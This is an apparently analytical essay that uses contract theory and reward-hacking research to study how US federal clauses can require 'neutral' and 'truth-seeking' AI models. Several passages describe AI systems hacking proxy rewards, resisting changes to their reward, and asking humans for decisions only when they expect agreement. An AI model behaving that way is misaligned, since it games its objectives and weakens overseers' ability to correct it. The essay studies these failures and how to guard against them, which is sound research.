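| The parties can't think of everything | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| A court can't verify the facts | No known technique can teach the goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave the gap to a judge | The designer leaves the gap to a third party |
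| A party gains by silence or vagueness | The designer hides information from the system, or the system protects its current reward |

They then borrow from Holmstrom and Milgrom the lesson that a weaker reward can work better. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for speed but hard to reward it for cooperating with other drivers, so the designer may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best. They also borrow from property-rights theory the idea of "selling the firm" to the agent, who as owner then bears every consequence of a decision. The equivalent for a photo-tagging system would be a reward that also depends on the social network's revenue, growth and any bad publicity.

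Other results concern future systems that might resist being changed. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a subordinate puts less effort into gathering information when the boss knows enough to overrule them, so human oversight may similarly reduce an AI system's effort. Work on signaling suggests that a well-aligned system would lose less by letting a human decide, so its willingness to ask could be a sign of alignment. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could choose to ask only when it expects the human to agree. The first reward function also affects how hard it will be to replace, just as an old contract sets the terms for bargaining over a new one.

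These are proposals for research. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the paper mostly conceptual and sets out an explicit version, in which a designer chooses the reward while anticipating how the model will respond.

The main claim of "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is that incomplete contracts work because courts and custom supply the terms they leave out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, knowing that the contract has implied terms and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. The employer knows this too, and can safely leave vases out of the contract.

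Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need outside help of this kind. They want systems that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and that count the predicted condemnation against those actions. They consider programming a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action varies too much. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, people won't mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred.

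LLMs have made part of this easier since 2018, because a model trained on so much human writing can predict that people will object to a broken vase. But the argument relies on the community having a fairly settled view, and people disagree about what "neutral" means. A model could predict exactly how each side would react to the food-assistance summary and still be unable to determine which answer the contract requires.

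### Two layers of specification

Incentives also work differently for a model than for a human worker. A worker reads the contract, thinks about the pay and decides what to do, whereas a reward function has its effect earlier, during training. The model has no salary to lose if the agency cancels the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and exclusion are hard to transfer to AI, and suggest building a counterpart to guilt into AI systems.

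The vendor does have money to lose, and it stands between the agency and the model, so there are two specifications. The agency specifies what it wants from the vendor in a contract and can enforce it with money. The vendor, or the developer behind it, specifies what it wants from the model through rewards, guidelines for the people who compare answers, and system prompts. It has to rely on training and instructions to make the model comply.

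The contract can fail while the training succeeds, or the reverse. A vendor might train its model on the published questions of a neutrality test. The model then does exactly what the vendor intended, but the agency gets balanced answers only on those questions. Or the vendor might sincerely want balance but hire hurried reviewers who prefer any answer containing the words "both sides raise valid points". Training then makes the phrase more common without necessarily making the answers more balanced. The agency sees a good score in both cases. A better contract could fix the first problem, but the second needs better training.

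Extending Baker's arithmetic shows how much the second layer matters. Suppose the contract uses the perfect measure from the first row of the table, but the vendor's only training signal pushes the model in the direction (1, −0.5). The vendor can choose how hard to push but not the direction. The best achievable surplus is again a tenth of the ideal, the same as if the contract had used the bad score. Good wording still gives the vendor a reason to look for a better signal.

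Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to the training layer. The quality of an answer has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. A parameter λ, between zero and one, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the model's behavior, as opposed to the goals the designer really has. If a dimension has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the model acts as though its weight were

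λr + (1 − λ)w,

or just (1 − λ)w if the evaluation leaves it out. The model has a limited budget of effort, so it puts too little into the omitted dimensions. If λ is one half and every weight is 1, a measured quality such as balance keeps its full weight, while an unmeasured one such as informativeness counts for half.

Wang and Huang's distortion index is the model's weight divided by the true weight. A developer can estimate the index before releasing a model because it can inspect its own evaluation system, whereas an employer can't inspect a worker's mind. An agency can't calculate the index from outside, but it could ask the vendor for it.

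They also prove that coverage gets worse as models use more tools, because the tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality to check, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 20 create 210. An evaluation team that can check five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 48% with 20.

In Baker's model, a single score recovers the whole surplus if it weights everything as the buyer does. Wang and Huang argue that even a single overall grade controls only one dimension, but they go too far in calling the distortion inevitable. The problem is more the weights than the number of scores, though a developer will rarely know whether its weights are right.

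Small errors in a proxy reward can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a system that receives a large reward for reaching a goal, then must wait a long time before trying again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of that reward for being at a useful intermediate stage. If the wait is long enough, the system gets the most reward by staying at that stage forever. Acknowledging uncertainty, as Executive Order 14319 requires, is a means of being truthful. A developer who rewards expressions of uncertainty for their own sake could get a chatbot that hedges about settled facts, such as the date of a treaty.

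### When can a proxy be safe?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if a machine keeps optimizing a proxy that omits something its designer cares about. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The paper models limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

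Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, a total of 16. Optimizing the proxy raises the total at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. Optimizing it further lowers the total. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Their main theorem generalizes the pattern. It assumes that:

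- more of any attribute is always better for the principal;
- limited resources force tradeoffs between attributes;
- the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, omits at least one, and never changes;
- the machine pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Then optimization eventually lowers the principal's utility to any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy if and only if the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a change in any direction must become impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough.

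The harm from omitting an attribute from a chatbot's score depends on how far that attribute can fall. If a neutrality score omits informativeness, the worst result is a chatbot that declines every political question, and the agency loses roughly what it paid plus the cost of switching. The harm can be much greater if the score omits accuracy, because a false answer might lead a caseworker to deny someone food assistance. In practice, the fall is limited because training stops at some point and a vendor with other customers won't sacrifice everything to one agency's score.

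*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test. A policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves, including any random choices. A proxy is "hackable" if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, together worth 2.

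The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If a system can also vary its behavior continuously, for instance by cleaning the kitchen 61% of the time instead of 60%, nearly all proxies can be hacked. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies allows such small changes in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The reason is similar to Baker's angle. Both rewards are linear in how often the system does each thing, so each has a direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions match, some small change in behavior raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

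An LLM's probabilities can also vary continuously, so the result should worry a vendor that trains a model to raise a neutrality score. But the proof covers only simplified environments with finitely many states and actions, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Under their definition, a proxy can count as hackable because it gives a low score to an excellent policy, which training is unlikely to find. Experiments have shown that specification gaming happens, but the theorem doesn't predict how often.

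If there are only finitely many policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the proof needs an extra condition to rule out a rare special case, but the conclusion otherwise holds. An agency choosing among five finished models is in roughly this position, so choosing by score is safer than having the vendor train toward the score, at least until vendors start preparing for the next purchase.

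The theorem doesn't identify the right score, so the agency still has to find it. The theorem also assumes that the agency knows how each model will behave in use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds that the guarantee for finite sets no longer holds when the reward is correct but the predictions about how the world will respond are wrong. A neutrality test with scripted conversations has this weakness, because employees will ask follow-up questions that the script leaves out.

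### A buyer who can revise the term

None of these theorems shows that a neutrality term must fail if the agency can change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result concerns a proxy that the principal sets once and never changes. In the second half of their paper, the principal can, at regular intervals, replace the proxy or switch the machine off.

Revising the proxy does not by itself guarantee improvement. In the worst case, the machine destroys a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The human then builds each proxy from the attributes that matter most at that moment. As long as the machine makes a small enough move, any gain in the proxy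 is a real gain, so the human can keep making progress by revising the proxy before the machine goes too far. If the machine can also hold omitted attributes constant, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

An agency could follow this method by testing for balance in the first year and adding a limit on refusals once employees complain that the chatbot won't answer. Several conditions have to hold:

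- The agency must notice when an omitted quality gets worse, which is easy for refusals and hard for a slight slant.
- It must revise the test faster than the vendor changes the model.
- It needs the right to revise, a kind of residual control right for which the vendor will want to be paid.

The vendor may also anticipate the revisions and lobby for an easier test, or hide results that would lead to a harder one, whereas the machine in the model only pursues its current proxy.

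A standard that is easier to meet uses the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), under which hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the principal worse off than some reference policy would. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in this sense. For an agency, the reference could be the model before the vendor trained it for neutrality. A contract could then require that the new version be no worse overall, although someone would still have to judge that.

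A buyer can also learn about a supplier through successive contracts. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal doesn't know what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, and learns by offering different contracts and watching the response. The principal makes some offers mainly to gather information, which it uses in later ones. An agency could do the same with short contracts that put different weights on balance and refusals, but a vendor that dislikes the terms may turn them down.

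## What the words can mean and how courts read vague terms

An agency that can revise its test every year must still decide what to test for. "Neutral", "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" each have several ordinary meanings, and a vendor can satisfy one meaning of a term while violating another.

### Four ways to be neutral

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot, "Should our state require photo ID to vote?" Four common meanings of "neutral" call for different answers.

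| Meaning of "neutral" | What the chatbot should write | What it could still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | An answer as long, polite and helpful as the one it would give if asked about dropping such a rule | Poor answers, if both are poor in the same way |
| Equal effect on readers | Whatever moves readers no further toward one side than the other | Weakening the more persuasive argument |
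| Balance between existing parties | The Republican and Democratic positions, at equal length | Leaving out views that neither party holds |
| Silence | A refusal | Not helping anyone understand the debate |

Suppose the chatbot writes one strong paragraph for each party's position. If readers find one paragraph much more convincing, the answer is balanced between the parties but doesn't have an equal effect. The vendor could even out the effect by weakening the more convincing paragraph, but then the answer would no longer represent both parties fairly. A refusal counts as silence, and also as equal treatment if the chatbot refuses everybody. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger. Even a bare fact can look like an endorsement. In the paper's example, a chatbot is asked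 how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools now get 30%, which a reader may take as approval of the figure.

### A baseline for "unbiased"

A contract that requires an "unbiased" chatbot needs a baseline to measure bias against, and the obvious baselines for political slant don't work well. Researchers have often given models political quizzes or opinion surveys and reported how far the answers fall from the quiz's midpoint or from public opinion. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these studies don't argue that either baseline is neutral. The midpoint depends on which questions the quiz's author chose, and public opinion differs between countries and changes over time.

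Bias between groups of people is easier to count, but the counts conflict. Suppose an agency uses an LLM to flag benefit applications that probably contain errors. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, set out a formula from earlier work on fairness that applies to any such system:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of applications that contain errors, and PPV is the share of flagged applications that contain errors. FNR is the share of applications with errors that the model misses, and FPR is the share of applications without errors that it flags.

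Suppose 20% of applications from one group contain errors and 10% from another. For both groups, the model catches 80% of the faulty applications, and half of the applications it flags are faulty. By those two measures it treats the groups equally. But it flags 20% of the correct applications from the first group and only about 9% from the second, so a person in the first group who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in the second. Equalizing those rates would make the groups unequal on at least one of the other two measures, unless the model made no mistakes or the groups had the same error rate.

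This conflict is often less severe in practice. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that came close on all the measures once they tolerated small differences. A contract can name the measures and set a tolerance for each. "Unbiased" then has a usable meaning for differences in errors between groups, but the contract still lacks a baseline for political slant.

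### Truth as an output, a method or an aim

Suppose an employee asks whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment in a rural county. If "truth-seeking" describes the output, the answer has to be correct, and nobody may be able to tell whether it is for years. If it describes a method, the model complies by drawing on the relevant studies and reporting how far they disagree, even if its forecast turns out wrong. If it describes an aim, the model has to want the right answer, and it isn't clear how a judge would establish that a model wants anything.

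The federal principle covers all of these. Its title names an aim, its requirement to be "truthful" concerns the output, and its duty to acknowledge uncertainty describes a method. A vendor whose chatbot makes a wrong forecast with proper caveats has followed the method, but an agency could still call the answer untruthful. Judging the output is sensible when the facts are settled, but method is a better test for open questions. Vought's memorandum also addresses method by allowing agencies to ask for the instructions for how a model should respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation".

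### Reading the neutrality principle closely

Under the neutrality principle, the model must not favor "ideological dogmas", and its developer must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments.

The word "intentionally" makes the developer's state of mind decisive. A slant in the food-assistance summary would count if it came from a guideline telling reviewers to prefer critical answers, but not if it came from the training text. Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent, but courts routinely infer intent from documents, and an email or a system prompt could settle an obvious case. The question is harder when a developer sees a slanted test result and releases the model anyway, because it knew about the slant but arguably didn't encode it. The wording may also discourage developers from running the test.

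Training a model to present both sides is deliberate too. Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher John Rawls, observe that being neutral still means affirming values such as tolerance and civility. Most people wouldn't call those values partisan, but the principle doesn't define where ideology begins.

Someone also has to decide which beliefs are dogmas, and few people would describe their own that way. Suppose an employee asks whether unconscious bias, which the order associates with DEI, affects hiring. Psychologists have studied the question, so under the truth-seeking principle the model should report what they found, including their disagreements. A vendor may still worry that an official will treat any answer that takes the concept seriously as dogma. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the order, argues that companies are expected to adopt "the administration's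 version of reality". On a narrower reading, the order is aimed at the distortion of facts, so an accurate account of research would not violate it. This reading fits the text better, but an official who disagrees can still end the contract and leave the vendor to contest the decision.

The ban on encoded judgments has an exception for those that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a partisan speech for an employee who asks for one. A developer may also build in a slant if the user can easily find out about it, so this part of the duty is about disclosure. That makes it easier to enforce, because a court can establish whether a document was available on a given day. But a member of the public who uses an agency's chatbot is also an end user, and probably can't see what the vendor gave the agency. Even if they could, disclosure might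 not protect them much. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

The duty on the model itself has no such exception. An agency could argue that a slant breaches the contract even if the developer disclosed it, and the vendor could reply that that reading would make the exception pointless.

### When an accurate answer favors one side

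Suppose an employee asks how often people impersonate other voters at the polls, and the best evidence shows that it is very rare. An accurate answer helps opponents of voter ID laws. If the best evidence also showed that such laws barely reduce turnout, an accurate answer about turnout would help supporters. Under the equal-effect meaning of "neutral", the chatbot would have to offset each answer somehow. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", which gives a less credible view the same standing as a credible one. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so making a model neutral may require including worse information.

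Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by applying neutrality only to questions of value. They ask whether people favor a carbon tax, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. A contract could give truth-seeking priority on factual questions. The order's wording allows this, since reporting a fact accurately isn't manipulation, but the order doesn't rank the two principles. Vought comes closest to ranking them, writing in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

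However, many political questions mix facts and values. Whether to require photo ID is a value question that depends on several facts, and a chatbot can favor one side by choosing which true facts to put first. Checking each sentence for accuracy won't reveal this.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Taking the middle position doesn't help, because moderation is a political position too. Nobody can reliably judge neutrality by its consequences, which are uncertain, or by intent, which is hidden. Training data and the people who rate answers also introduce bias. A model that is neutral on average can still give slanted answers, because its answers vary.

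They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques for this and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning users' freedom to get the information they choose.

| Technique | What it involves | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
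| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labeling a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering consistently across users and similar topics | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
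| System transparency | Publishing the system's biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offering users many systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Some of these techniques are opposites. Uniform neutrality gives a Republican and a Democrat the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones. A single vendor can't supply the diversity of a whole market, though an agency could buy two or three models. A contract that required approximate neutrality would therefore still need to name a technique.

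Philosophers who defend neutrality tend to defend a narrow version of it. As Dai and Xiao explain, Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that the three can't all hold at once. He gave up on neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people come to value. Neutrality of aim requires only that the state not try to favor one view of the good life over another. Neutrality of justification requires that the reasons for a policy not depend on one such view being superior. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it, such as tolerance.

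A vendor could meet a standard of justification by defending each of its guidelines without assuming that one side is right. A guideline to summarize each side's arguments would pass. Guidelines to emphasize harm to the poor or the cost to taxpayers would probably fail. An outsider could check this by reading the guidelines, without measuring the model's effect on readers. But a clever vendor can find a neutral-sounding reason for a slanted guideline.

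Stray and colleagues base their own definition of neutrality on how much each side of an issue approves of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first rule out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Suppose a refusal scores 0.30 with both sides, a balanced summary scores 0.70 and 0.68, and a one-sided answer scores 0.80 and 0.40. The refusal has no gap, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the summary. The summary is then the neutral answer because its gap is 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the one-sided answer.

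This definition reflects the view that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. A court could also check whether a model meets it, because surveys can measure approval. The researchers found answers that did well with both sides on all 20 issues they tested. But someone must choose whom to survey and which question divides the sides. An answer could also win approval by flattering everyone instead of informing them.

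The arguments for impossibility convincingly rule out perfect neutrality, but contracts rarely require perfection. Roofers give guarantees even though no roof keeps out water in every conceivable storm. A neutrality term can work if the parties agree on a version of neutrality that someone can check and on how large a departure counts as a breach.

### How a vague term can bind

Lawyers would add that a term can bind a vendor even if the parties don't agree on these details in advance. Thomas (2025) explains in *Rational Contract Design* that a term is vague to the extent that its content has to come from whoever interprets it rather than from its drafters. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, makes a similar distinction for laws. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards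 take more effort to follow and apply because drivers and judges have to work out what they require.

Scott and Triantis (2006) apply this reasoning to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*. Parties who write "best efforts" leave a court to choose the proxies later, when it knows what happened. They save the cost of planning for situations that never arise, and if they settle, they may also avoid the cost of litigation.

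Vagueness can also reduce gaming. A vendor can't train its model on the questions of a neutrality test if it knows only that a judge may someday ask whether the model was neutral. It has to consider many possible tests, and the easiest way to prepare for all of them may be to make the model neutral. Scott and Triantis use an example from baseball, where teams avoid paying players for each home run because a player might then try for one when the team needs something else. Bonuses for All-Star selection are more common because they depend on an overall judgment. But vagueness helps only if the tests a court might choose are related to what the buyer wants.

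The court doesn't have to be very accurate. In another of their examples, a seller can save $200 by delivering a product with an ordinary finish instead of a premium one, and the damages for doing so are $400. If the court would find a breach 75% of the time when the seller cheats, cheating costs an average of $300 in damages. If it would wrongly find a breach less than 25% of the time when the seller performs, performing costs less than $100 in damages. The seller therefore does better by performing. More generally, this is true when

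(q₁ − q₀) × D > S,

where q₁ and q₀ are the chances of losing in court after cheating and after performing, D is the damages and S is the saving from cheating. Suppose a vendor could save $3 million by neglecting neutrality and would pay $10 million for a breach. Its chance of losing would have to be more than 30 percentage points higher with a slanted model than with a neutral one. If judges can't tell the two apart, the difference is zero, and raising the damages won't help.

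Courts enforce vague terms. Scott and Triantis describe *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing*, in which Falstaff had bought most of another brewer's distribution network and promised to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The judge measured its performance against the sales of two other brewers of roughly similar size and location. But judges disagree about how much effort the phrase requires. Some equate it with good faith, some require reasonable diligence, and some ask what effort a company would have made if it had owned the whole business. An earlier study of the cases found that courts generally allowed distributors to supply any effort above zero. It is also unclear whether courts distinguish "best efforts" from "reasonable efforts", the wording of the General Services Administration's autumn 2026 clause.

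Courts can be less flexible with precise terms. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published oil price, but that price stopped tracking the market after the government regulated oil in the 1970s. The court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis point out that the airline's contract could have allowed for "any other appropriate index", which would have invited the court to pick one. A contract that names a neutrality test could include similar wording in case the test goes out of date.

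Judges also interpret vague words by looking at the words around them. Under one maxim, *ejusdem generis*, examples limit a general term to things of a similar kind. An appeals court held that keeping a dog was not "good cause" for eviction under a lease that listed causes such as unpaid rent and physical hazards. A vendor accused of favoring libertarian economics could likewise argue that "ideological dogmas such as DEI" doesn't cover it because it isn't similar to DEI, while the agency could reply that both are ideologies. Vought omits "such as DEI" when restating the principle, which weakens the vendor's argument but also removes the only example of a dogma. Another maxim gives neighboring words related meanings, which would support reading "neutral, nonpartisan tools" as requiring balance between political parties.

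Thomas objects that the theory of choosing between vague and precise terms ignores how people usually negotiate, and that practicing lawyers hardly know of it. The objection applies strongly to the federal terms, because the White House chose the main words before any vendor and agency could weigh the costs.

### Who bears the risk of an ambiguous word

The Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, an archived page of a litigation manual, defines a term in a US government contract as ambiguous if more than one meaning is reasonably consistent with the language. Courts generally interpret ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them, usually the government. Under the opinion in *Interstate General Government Contractors Inc*, a contractor's interpretation prevails if it is reasonable. A vendor might therefore choose whichever reasonable meaning of "neutral" costs least to implement, such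 as refusing all political questions.

But the contractor must ask about an ambiguity before bidding if it is "patent", meaning obvious from the contract. PubKGroup reports a case in which a construction contract was unclear about which party had to supply circuit breakers. The contractor hadn't asked, and lost on that issue. Blank Rome's *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities* quotes the test, which is whether the contractor could have discovered the problem "by reasonable and customary care". After so much public argument over "neutral", a vendor would struggle to claim it hadn't noticed the ambiguity. "Readily accessible" is more likely to count as a hidden ambiguity, because it seems clear at first but leaves open whether a document on the developer's website is enough.

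The contractor must also show that it relied on its interpretation when preparing its offer, as Rawat explains. Together, these rules encourage vendors to settle the meaning early. A vendor could ask before bidding whether equal treatment of mirrored requests would satisfy the term. If the agency answers, the term becomes more precise. If it doesn't, the vendor at least has a record that it asked.

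### Custom and precedent

Courts look to ordinary business practice to interpret words such as "reasonable". Bagchi argues that the relevant context is usually the parties' market rather than anything specific to them. George Triantis notes in *Marquette Lawyer* (2015) that vague standards bring industry practice and the parties' past dealings into the interpretation. According to Ward & Berry's *Contract Interpretation*, such evidence also often determines whether a government contract term is ambiguous.

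There is little established practice for model neutrality. The closest thing to a custom is the paired-prompt test, which sends a model mirrored requests from opposing political sides and compares the answers. Vought gives it as an example of the vendor evaluations an agency may ask to see, so a judge looking for a proxy might start there. But Stray and colleagues criticize developers' own neutrality tests as proprietary and opaque, and say the tests lack rigorous definitions of "balance", "bias" and "neutral". Hickok (2026) points out that the OMB memorandum allows vendors to evaluate themselves. If courts treated those evaluations as industry custom, vendors would in effect set their own standard. Fisher and colleagues suggest a voluntary code of conduct like those in journalism, which could eventually provide a better standard.

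A judge could also compare a model with its competitors, as in *Bloor*. That comparison worked because beer sales are easy to count and the other brewers had a strong incentive to sell their own beer. Rival AI developers have no similar incentive to make their models neutral. Stray and colleagues found that the default answers of four of the five models they tested leaned liberal, so a comparison with the market could excuse the slant that the White House wanted to remove.

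Precedent will take time to develop. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a draft clause, published that March, that would write the order's principles into contracts. Once a court has interpreted a vague term, later parties in the same jurisdiction have a better idea of what it means, but somebody has to bring the first case. An extreme case would be easy to decide. For example, a hidden system prompt instructing the model to praise one political party would violate all four meanings of "neutral", and the prompt itself would prove intent. But for the food-assistance summary, a judge would have no precedent or settled custom to rely on.

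## Evidence from drafting: the US clauses of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and October 2026, federal officials wrote the executive order's two principles into contract terms several times, and vendors and advocacy groups commented on some of the drafts. The wording that remained is evidence of how much each side thought it could promise or prove.

### What the OMB memorandum asks for

In OMB's guidance of December 2025, Vought tells agencies to get enough information from a vendor to determine whether its model complies with the principles. Every solicitation for an LLM must ask for four things:

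- an acceptable use policy, which separates permitted uses from forbidden ones;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

None of these four items requires the model to behave in a particular way, so a vendor could supply them all with a badly slanted chatbot. An agency that wants more, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask how the developer trained, tested and configured it. But the memorandum does not set a minimum score on any test.

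Agencies also had until March 11, 2026, to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The employee who complained about the food-assistance summary would therefore know where to send the complaint, but the official who received it would still have no standard for judging it.

The memorandum then directs agencies to identify requirements that are "material to eligibility and payment". A requirement is material if it is so important that the agency can refuse to pay, or end the contract, when the vendor doesn't meet it. The memorandum identifies these requirements by a cross-reference to "(a) and (b)", which most naturally refers to the two lists of documents, basic and additional, just before it in the appendix. A later passage, which refers to the "documentation described in Sections 1(a) and 1(b)", supports this reading. On that reading, a vendor risks its payment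 by withholding a model card, but not by delivering a slanted model.

However, paragraphs a and b in the main body of the memorandum also tell agencies to add terms on compliance with the principles to new and existing contracts. If the cross-reference is to those paragraphs, the model's conduct is material too. The same sentence allows an agency to end the contract when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance", which describes a model that violates the principles slightly better than it describes a missing document. The first reading is still stronger, but the Energy Department's clause, which came a few months later, made compliance with the principles themselves a condition of payment.

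### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages contracts that many agencies use to buy commercial products, so its wording applies across much of the government. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a third version that took effect on October 19. Most of the clause is about the security and ownership of government data. GSA rewrote the short part about the model's values in each revision.

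| | March draft | June proposal | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Truth | Truthful; historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity | The same | Accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity |
| Neutrality | A neutral tool that doesn't favor dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | The same without the example, plus a list of ways to introduce bias | No duty |
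| Government tests | On benchmarks that can stay secret | Secret unless the government uses them against the vendor | The right to test remains |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| What the vendor pays for removing the system | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs up to a cap, after a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the order's value |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the principles almost word for word. It defined twelve terms, including "Custom Development" and "Service Provider", but not "neutral", "ideological" or "commercial efforts". It also left out the order's exception for judgments that the user asked for or can easily find out about, so a vendor could no longer defend a built-in slant by saying it had disclosed it.

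In place of a definition, GSA gave the government the right to test the deployed system at any time for bias, truthfulness or "unsolicited ideological content". Officials didn't have to show the vendor the questions or the method, so a vendor could fail a test without learning what was on it. In practice, whoever wrote the benchmark would have decided what "neutral" meant.

The March draft would also have let OMB help fill the gap later. On request, the vendor had to make the system follow, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract. This would have given OMB some of the residual control rights, because a new memorandum could change the vendor's obligations. The agency and the vendor knew most about a particular chatbot but had less freedom to change the terms. For an individual order, they could agree to revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy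 and model updates, but not the one containing the principles.

Other parts of the draft limited how a vendor could comply. The draft barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's or developer's own discretionary policies, which would have made it hard to achieve neutrality by declining political questions. It also restricted human review of government data, including the chatbot's answers, to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Agencies have good reasons to keep a vendor's staff from reading their conversations, but this makes it hard for the vendor to check whether the answers are balanced.

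In June, GSA softened much of the clause but tightened the duty on values. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, call this the one area where the new version was stricter. They explain that because the revision removed the phrase "commercial efforts", a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices.

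The June version also listed ways a vendor might break the rule. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a ban on intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", retrieved documents, system prompts or other configuration. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. Pullin and colleagues think the list made the ban harder to evade. It would also have helped a court, because most of these methods leave records and a judge could look for an instruction that favors one party. But the list covers only how a judgment gets into the model. GSA still didn't define "ideological" and, like OMB, left out the order's only example of a dogma.

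GSA strengthened the contractor's promise but made the penalties for breaking it milder. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe removal costs only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding, and the contractor would not have to reveal its source code, weights or trade secrets.

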